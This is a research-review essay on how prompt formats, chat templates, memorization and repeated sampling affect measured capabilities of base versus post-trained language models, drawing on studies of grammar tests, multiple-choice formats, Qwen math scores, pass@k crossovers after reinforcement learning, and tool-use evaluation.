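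These results are only indirect evidence about base models. Three of the six models were versions of Flan-T5, which Google had trained to follow instructions, and two of the three OpenAI models also had further training. Hu and Levy describe the sixth, text-curie-001, as essentially a plain language model. If even instruction-tuned models know more grammar than their answers suggest, base models might do worse still when questioned, but this study can't establish that. The prompts also included no solved examples, which might have improved the answers.

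Researchers disagree more deeply about what a failure means. The linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time doesn't help it recover from a mistake as it might help a person. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities for sentences can contain information that it fails to use when answering a question, so a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the grammatical rule. Their conclusion seems right for claims about grammar, but a wrong answer is still good evidence that the model can't explain or apply the rule on request.

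Outsiders can't always measure a model's probabilities directly. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide their token probabilities. OpenAI also stopped users from obtaining the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the chess-playing model, so outsiders could no longer use it to score answers of their own choosing.

### Why smaller models may lose more

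Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same idea on true base models. They borrowed the term "task demands" from research on children, where a child may understand something but fail a test because the instructions are confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank predicted that such demands would hurt the performance of small models, like that of young children, more than the performance of larger models.

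They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. In two of the tasks, they compared letting a model write an answer with using its probabilities to choose one from a fixed set. One task asked for the next group of digits in a pattern. The other used trick questions, such as "A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat?" The correct answer is $1.50, though $3 is tempting.

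The other two tasks compared direct probabilities with questions about language. One used passages whose last word depends on the whole text, and the other used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In all four tasks, the gap between the easier and harder formats tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), last words (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for trick questions. The Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others, were the main exception.

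The same thing happened as a single model trained. Hu and Frank tested ten versions of OLMo 7B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. The model soon scored high on predicting last words when its probabilities were measured directly, but it improved more gradually when asked the equivalent question. On digit patterns, it at first improved faster at choosing an answer than at writing one.

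However, guessing could produce part of the result in the tasks that compare choosing an answer with writing one. A model with no skill still gets about half of two-choice questions right, but it will hardly ever write the right answer. Hu and Frank measured the gap between choosing and writing in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A model with no skill that scores 50 percent when choosing and 1 percent when writing has a gap of 4.6, while a good model that scores 80 and 60 percent has a gap of only about 1.

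The trick questions show another weakness of forced choice. Small models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred an unusual answer that wasn't among the choices, so giving them credit for the right answer would be generous. The results on grammar and last words are more convincing, because guessing doesn't give either format an advantage there.

### When a model can use lettered choices

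The lettered format is less of a problem for larger models, and the full-answer format can understate their ability. Gu and colleagues compared lettered and full-answer scores for 15 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using ten multiple-choice tests and five solved examples in each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but clearly above it with full answers.

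The result was reversed for the strongest models. Llama3-70B got 93.7 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions right with letters but only 69.0 percent with full answers. A list of options probably helps a capable model because the model can compare the options and rule out the worst. The list also makes clear how detailed the answer should be.

This difference makes many published scores misleading. On a public leaderboard that used full answers, Llama2-13B scored 59.4 percent on ARC-Challenge and Llama3-8B scored 60.2, so they seemed about equal. In Meta's own tests with letters, they scored 67.6 and 78.6 percent, an 11-point difference that the full-answer format had hidden. Both sources used 25 solved examples, so a reader who saw only the name of the test and the number of examples could not have known that the formats differed.

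A model can learn the lettered format during pretraining, without instruction tuning. Gu and colleagues tracked one version of OLMo 7B on MMLU, which tests 57 subjects. At first, its lettered score was no better than guessing, while its full-answer score was already rising. After about 400 billion tokens, it began to learn the lettered format, and its lettered score eventually rose well above its full-answer score. Someone who tested it only with letters would probably have concluded that it learned these subjects later than it did.

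Gu and colleagues therefore recommend running both formats and keeping the better score. Picking the higher of two scores inflates the result slightly through chance, but this should add less than a percentage point on a test with over 1,000 questions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later version of OLMo, follows this rule.

Small details of the prompt still affect the model's answers. Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list so that it matches the token in the answer, since a token often includes the space before it. They also balance the answer letters across the solved examples, because four examples with the answer A could make a model favour A.

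### How researchers choose a format now

Researchers still use different formats to test base models. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) tested its models without a chat template, using answer letters for MMLU and the most probable full answer for ARC. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build an open search system, also tested base models on benchmarks that don't require instruction following.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, criticised earlier standards for choosing formats partly because those formats gave higher scores. They wanted tests that give developers useful information during training. They thought a good test should show a model improving as it trains, distinguish its scores clearly from guessing, and rank models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. They applied these criteria to 26 models with 2 billion parameters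 and 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish.

They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option won. Full answers won 76 percent of their comparisons and letters won 20 percent. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61 and 38 percent. These comparisons used only Norwegian and Finnish tasks, because the French and Spanish tests didn't offer both formats.

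The small models' trouble with letters is unsurprising because each had trained on only 100 billion tokens, well short of the point at which OLMo began to learn letters. Full answers also did better overall for the larger models, which is more surprising because Gu and colleagues found that strong models scored higher with letters. But a format that gives a high final score can still be a poor guide to progress early in training, and Qian and colleagues included many early checkpoints.

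They also tested a hybrid format, which lists the options without letters and then compares the probabilities of the full answers. The model can see all the choices but doesn't have to match them to symbols. This format worked well for the larger models in Norwegian. A model that does well in the hybrid format but badly with letters probably has trouble with the symbols.

The choice of score mattered even more than the format. For the small models, the probability of the right answer was the better score in 93 percent of its comparisons, while accuracy was better in only 6 percent. If the right answer's probability rises from 5 to 20 percent during training but a wrong answer stays at 25 percent, accuracy on that question remains at zero even though the model has improved.

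In one example, two reasonable set-ups ranked six Norwegian models in nearly opposite orders, reversing 12 of the 15 pairs. The model that came first with full answers and accuracy came last with letters and answer probabilities. The set-ups also combined scores differently, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone. Still, a company that used such a test to choose its training data could easily choose wrongly.

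Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a steady, consistent score might still measure something too narrow. They couldn't check which format came closest to what each model knows, because nobody has an independent record of that knowledge. Their results also come from four European languages and only three larger models.

Changing the order of the options is a simpler check that works at any size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models trained on it, found that some prompts made base models strongly favour A or B. The researchers averaged results over several prompts and both orders, so a model that always picks A scores exactly 50 percent on a two-choice test. Averaging prevents a preference for one letter from looking like knowledge, but it can't recover knowledge that the preference hides.

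### Putting a base model inside a chat template

The tests described so far asked for short answers. Mathematics problems usually require several steps of written work, and a format can disrupt any step. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math family of mathematics models. They gave the models problems from five tests, always took the most probable next token, and allowed up to 3,000 tokens per answer.

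Some prompts contained only the problem. Others put it inside Qwen's chat template, with a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning, or added four solved examples. The R1 template, named after a DeepSeek model, described a conversation in which an assistant thinks before it answers. These are the average scores over the five tests:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
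|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four solved examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Removing the chat template raised the larger model's average by 11.7 points. Some of the tests are small, but the gain is roughly four times the standard error. A score of zero with the R1 template can't mean that the model knew no mathematics, because the same weights solved over a third of the problems without the template.

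The chat template doesn't have this effect on every base model. Liu and colleagues gave several models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response was an attempt to answer or merely continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek base models attempted an answer more often with the R1 template than without one, probably because its description of a helpful assistant made an answer a more natural continuation. All the Qwen2.5 models, however, attempted to answer every question without a template.

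Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data explains this. Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. If these were joined into ordinary text, with no markers between question and answer, a bare problem would resemble the start of a training document, and adding the template would weaken the resemblance. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly warns that the Qwen2.5 base models could already follow instructions and may not represent base models in general. These models were trained only to predict the next token, but some of their training text was much like a chat.

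Further training provides more evidence that the templates had hidden some skill. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct final answers. When the training problems were suitable, its average rose to about 40 percent with each of three formats (the problem alone, the chat template and the R1 template). With the chat template, training on simple school problems nearly doubled its accuracy on the much harder test problems. Those problems are unlikely to have taught it that much new mathematics.

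### Had the models already seen the problems?

A high score on a bare problem could also come from memory. Test problems and their solutions are often online, usually without chat markers. If a model has memorised such a page, the bare problem matches the start of the page exactly, while a template adds text that was not on the page. Removing the template could then improve recall without revealing any skill at solving new problems.

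*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that Qwen had seen some of these tests. The researchers gave models only the first part of a problem and checked whether they could write the rest word for word. One problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, including the number 2²⁴, and then gave the right answer, 7.

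A model can't deduce that number from those opening words. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6 percent of them exactly and gave the right final answer to 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen models, neither model completed any problem exactly.

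So the MATH-500 scores in particular are poor evidence of mathematical skill. But Wu and colleagues also confirmed that the chat template greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models on this test. The format therefore has a real effect, even if much of what the template suppresses is memorization.

Comparing the two studies helps to show whether memory explains the whole effect. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three of the tests that both groups used:

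| Test | Problems completed exactly from the first 60% | Score with the problem alone | Score with the chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 69.0% | 50.6% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 45.8% | 38.6% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 21.3% | 9.9% |

The template cut the model's Minerva Math score by 11.4 points, which is more than half the score and well beyond what chance would normally produce. The proportional loss was larger than on the other two tests, even though the model could complete only 1 of the 272 Minerva Math problems. This suggests that memory is not the whole explanation, because if it were, the template should have done the least harm on this test.

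The smaller model's results support this argument less well. The template lowered its Minerva score only from 15.1 to 12.5 percent, which could easily be chance, but lowered its MATH-500 score from 61.8 to 33.0 percent. That pattern is closer to what we would expect if the model were relying on memory. Also, a model that can't complete a problem word for word might still have learned from a reworded copy or a very similar problem.

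For a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. With the chat template, the Qwen models' accuracy fell steadily as the problems got longer. Without it, accuracy was highest on problems with three steps and then declined. Since the models could not have memorised these problems, the format can affect more than recall. But three-step problems should be harder than one-step problems, so the higher accuracy on them suggests that the bare prompt had flaws of its own.

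The Qwen models did have some real mathematical skill. Rewarding correct answers on the random problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond the model's best of 16 attempts before training. The same training did not achieve this with Llama. Random rewards had raised Qwen's MATH-500 score but did not reliably improve its performance on the random problems. Wu and colleagues concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from recalling old answers. This also weakens the training evidence from Liu and colleagues, whose final tests included MATH-500.

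The Qwen result therefore clearly shows that a template can lower a base model's score, but it is a doubtful measure of how much problem-solving skill the template hid. A better estimate would come from testing several families of base models on new word problems, with and without a template. The families should differ widely in how many chat-like questions and answers their pretraining data includes. If Liu and colleagues are right about Qwen's data, the template should lower scores most for the models that learned from bare question-and-answer text.

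## What a chat-style evaluation misses

A better prompt made GPT-4o much stronger at chess, and removing a chat template raised the mathematics scores of Qwen's base models. Cases like these support a general argument about tests held as a chat:

1. A chat score depends on the pretrained weights, the post-training, the chat template and the prompt, all at once.
2. Changing the post-training, the template or the prompt can change the score greatly.
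3. So a low chat score does not show that the pretrained model lacks the skill.

The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that chat tests can miss a skill, not how often they do or whether a missed skill would be useful to someone who has only the chat product.

### How much the argument establishes

A score depends on more than these four things. The researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game, to find questions it would get wrong. The game used a version of GPT-3 further trained on adventure stories, and it controlled much of the prompt and the sampling settings. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it got half of them right. Luck may explain part of that, because retesting only the failed questions will usually produce some successes even if the setup hasn't changed.

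There is strong evidence that changing the format or training can greatly change a score, but it doesn't show that such changes usually do. The template that hurt Qwen made Llama's base model more likely to attempt an answer, and people who try a new prompt and see no difference probably rarely report it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common hidden abilities are.

Unlike the template and the prompt, post-training changes the weights. A chat version that does worse than its base model may therefore have lost the skill, in which case no prompt would bring it back.

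A low chat score is still evidence that the skill is missing. Suppose a tester initially gives a model a 50 percent chance of having a skill, and a model without it would fail the test 95 percent of the time. If a model with the skill would fail 20 percent of the time, one failure lowers the tester's estimate to 17 percent. If the skill depends on an unusual format, and a model with it would fail 80 percent of the time, the same failure lowers the estimate only to 46 percent. Testers rarely know which case applies.

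How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to conclude. A school choosing a tutoring product needs to know how it answers pupils who type ordinary questions. A low chat score is direct evidence of that, however capable the underlying base model is. But a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what anyone could get the model to do. The same score is much less informative here, because people who have the weights can remove the template, write any prompt, sample thousands of answers and train the model further.

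Skilled users of a chat product can't change the model's weights or chat template, but they can ask the model to write out the moves of a chess game so far before it gives the next one. Anyone who claims that a product lacks a skill should therefore specify whether the claim covers users who know such tricks.

### Claims of inability

Gwern (2020) told GPT-3's users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that when GPT-3 seemed to fail, he nearly always found a working prompt and settings eventually, and he concluded that the failure had been his own.

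One of the GPT-3 paper's worst results was on a test of word meanings, where Brown and colleagues found no phrasing that made GPT-3 do better than guessing. Branwen later reported that better prompting could raise the score above 70 percent.

The reasoning behind the maxim is that a model has a skill if at least one prompt brings it out. One convincing success is therefore enough to show the skill, but no number of failures can rule it out, because they can't cover every possible prompt. A lucky guess, a memorised solution or a leaked answer does not count as a convincing success. Branwen's own record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose the tasks and judged the results himself.

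An obvious objection to the maxim is that it makes claims of inability untestable, because however many prompts fail, someone can still say that the right one hasn't been found. Taken literally, the maxim also implies that every model, even one with no training, can do everything if the number of attempts has no limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that with enough attempts, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

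To be useful, a claim that a model can't do something therefore has to state the limits of the testing behind it. For example, a tester might report that a model solved none of 50 problems without fine-tuning. The report would add that the tester used five prompts in each of three formats (a document to continue, a set of solved examples and a chat) and made 300 attempts per prompt at each problem, or 225,000 attempts in total, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. If a prompt fails in all 300 attempts at a problem, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the prompt's success rate on that problem is below 1 percent.

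Other people can test a claim like this. If someone finds a prompt that works within the same limits, the original search was not good enough. If someone succeeds only after 50,000 attempts or a month of fine-tuning, the claim stands, and the result shows roughly how much work it takes to obtain the skill. The stated limits should cover fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can't replace the search for formats, since Chapman found that a bad chess layout still hurt GPT-3.5's performance after fine-tuning.

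The tester can also check the search method on a model with a known hidden skill. For example, an open model may play chess well only when the prompt is a game record. A team that didn't know this could try its usual set of prompts on the model and see whether they reveal the ability. If they don't, the team's failure to find other skills is weak evidence that those skills are absent.

Someone who believes a model has a hidden skill should also say which prompt is likely to reveal it, and should become less confident as reasonable attempts fail.

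### Random numbers, games and poems

In the chess comparisons, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had started from the same weights. Comparing a base model with its own chat versions avoids this problem. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1 with four post-trained versions. One was Meta's chat model, and the other three came from a recipe called Tulu. The first Tulu version learned only by imitating sample answers (SFT), the second also learned from pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and the full version added reinforcement learning.

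The tasks required unpredictable output. West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, which people also tend to pick, and Meta's chat model gave it most of the time. The base model favoured 7 too, but much less. By a standard measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from equal frequencies as the base model. Changing the temperature didn't remove the bias.

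When the models produced ten numbers in a row, the larger Tulu versions spread their choices more evenly than the base model, but partly by avoiding repeats. Every post-trained version most often produced ten different numbers, which a fair process would do only about once in 650 sequences. The base model most often produced three repeats, as did a computer's random-number generator.

West and Potts then had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program countered whichever move the model was most likely to make. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the versions with 70 billion parameters:

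| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | +71.4 |
| Llama-3.1 base | −15.0 | +51.0 |
| Tulu SFT | −21.3 | +6.2 |
| Tulu DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu full | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The gap in hide-and-seek is large. Meta's chat model was found in 69 percent of rounds, while a player that always hides in the same place loses every round against the same opponent.

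There is less evidence on creative writing. Human judges compared short poems by the base model, Meta's chat model and the full Tulu model in contests on four topics, with five poems from each model. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, but poems by the chat models won all four for pleasantness and three of the four for the poem people liked best. Judges' preferences agreed more with pleasantness than with originality. Since post-training often relies on human preferences, this may help explain why chat models write the way they do.

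Each model received the task in its own usual format, so these comparisons changed both the template and the weights. Giving the post-trained models the base model's plain prompt would show how much of the difference comes from each. Whether answering "7" shows a missing skill is also debatable, since a chat model with a code tool could call a random-number generator and outperform the base model at this task.

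Still, the results suggest that post-training can make a model's answers less varied. If a model's answers to a problem are all similar, trying again won't help much when the first answer is wrong.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

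pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, a tester collects n answers, counts the c correct ones, and estimates the chance that a random selection of k would include a correct one:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If one of four answers is correct, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50 percent.

A model can be better at one attempt and worse at many. Here is an invented case with equal numbers of easy and hard problems:

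| | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 2% | 21% | 96% |
| Trained model | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

Yue and colleagues looked for this pattern in models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, they compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that had only this post-training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each Minerva Math problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

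They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and does not teach it new ones. Similar results for programming and image-based problems are less relevant to base models, because those comparisons started from models that already had some post-training.

This much sampling takes a lot of compute. Yue and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens per answer and treated 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic. With 1,024 attempts, a single problem could take nearly 17 million tokens, and 128 attempts at all 272 Minerva problems could take 570 million. Real totals would be lower, since most answers stop before the limit, but no ordinary user would sample this much to get one answer.

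With so many attempts, a model might also get the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and for 5 of 6 on AIME, a math competition, excluding one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses evidently don't explain most of the successes, at least on these problems.

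The researchers gave the base models the same prompt as the trained ones, with no solved examples, and found that the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless output. This probably lowered their single-attempt scores, so part of the benefit of training may have been learning to answer in the required format. For example, if a model attempts the problem 30 percent of the time and gets 10 percent of those attempts right, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. With 128 samples, it has a 98 percent chance of at least one correct answer. Sampling many times can make up for a vague prompt, although a better prompt would take much less compute.

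### A closer look at the crossovers

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned how often base models really overtake their trained versions. The pass@k estimates for different numbers of attempts reuse the same answers, so an error at one point on the curve tends to affect nearby points. Yang therefore counted a crossover as real only if the evidence, assessed over the whole curve at once, showed the trained model ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one.

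Of nine publicly available trained models tested at the usual length limits, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the nine came from the set of models that Yue and colleagues had used.

The length limit alone could change the verdict. The following results are for DeepScaleR-1.5B and the model it started from, tested on the same 1,000 problems:

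| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off | DeepScaleR's answers cut off | Does the starting model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but the evidence is too weak |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

An answer that runs out of tokens before reaching its conclusion counts as wrong. The starting model wrote longer answers, so a tight limit hurt it more. It isn't strictly a base model, because it had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. On 1,060 fresh competition problems with a 32,000-token limit, two small models fell behind their starting model somewhere between roughly 10 and 60 attempts, but two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

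Yang's cleanest test started from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and used 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. Four versions trained with reinforcement learning all fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead throughout. So the effect Yue and colleagues described occurs in some models, but the early graphs made it look more general than the evidence supported.

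The losses at large numbers of attempts came entirely from 2 to 3 percent of the problems a starting model could solve, which the trained model never solved. In Yang's example, one starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, each in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Among problems that the starting models had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts, most of those still solvable after training had become several times easier.

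On these lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers properly but repeatedly gave the same wrong result. Yang gave the trained models the opening of a correct solution from the starting model, up to 4,096 tokens long, to continue, but most of the problems stayed unsolved. This completion-style prompt provides a lot of help, since it contains part of the answer. That most problems still went unsolved suggests that training had damaged the ability to solve them, and that the usual prompt was not just hiding it.

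One reason this happens is that a common training method learns nothing from a problem the model always fails. The method samples a group of answers to one problem, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and adjusts the weights according to

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the right ones become more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time will get all eight answers wrong 92 percent of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses a simplified model to show how training can then converge on a wrong approach before any of the rare correct solutions are sampled. The paper predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the base model can barely solve, which fits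 Yang's results.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable for the first time during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. The model can learn from these problems despite the zero advantages described above, because a later group of attempts may include a success.

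Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, went further by adding outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that a model needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and 10 that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these problems and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over five starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Several of the starting models had already been post-trained, and the stronger model's solutions could have taught them new methods. The result shows that training can extend what a model solves, but not that the base models already had these skills.

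### What completion-style tests miss

Completion-style tests also miss some abilities. A fixed document can't show whether a model asks for missing information or changes its answer when a user points out a mistake. A test that allows only a few tokens for a chess move also leaves no room for the long chains of thought that reasoning models depend on. These models won far more games than other chat models in *LLM CHESS*.

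Repeating a tool-use test won't show what a model can do if each attempt allows too few steps. For example, to find which country a film's director comes from, a model must first search for the director's name, then use that name in a second search. If each attempt allows only one search, a hundred attempts won't supply the second step. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures success while varying both the number of attempts and the number of search rounds in each.

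Researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning on 200 search questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five rounds of searching. On 100 questions that needed two linked searches, the starting model solved 77 and the trained one solved 81. A version trained to imitate expert searches solved 73. On mathematics problems without search, which were not part of the training, the starting model and the reinforcement-learning model both solved 84.

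Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to do things it couldn't do before, but the gain is small. The trained model solved five linked-search questions that the starting model had missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. The contrast with imitation is stronger. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained by imitation missed, while the reverse happened once. The study doesn't show how a true base model would do with a search tool, because the model they call the base is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

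A base model can take part in an exchange if a program handles the other side, as in the chess loop. A similar program could write search results into a document and let the model continue. A fair test of a base model's tool use would need such a program and a document format in which searches look natural. A failure could come from the program, the format, or the model.

### Who can test the base model

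A skill that appears only in a rare format, or once in a hundred attempts, is of little use to most people. A chat user who needs one correct answer can't read through a hundred and may not recognise the right one. But someone with the weights and an automatic way to check answers, such as tests for a computer program, can leave a computer to keep trying. At a 1 percent success rate, it will need 100 attempts on average. Strong chess in an odd format is harmless, but a company worried about a dangerous skill should want to know about rare successes before it releases the weights.

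Outsiders can do this kind of testing only on open models. West and Potts, Yue and colleagues, and Yang all used open weights, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, outside testers can report only how the product performs with the prompts and settings its interface allows. They would need the weights to find out whether the base model can do more, and only the developer can provide them.
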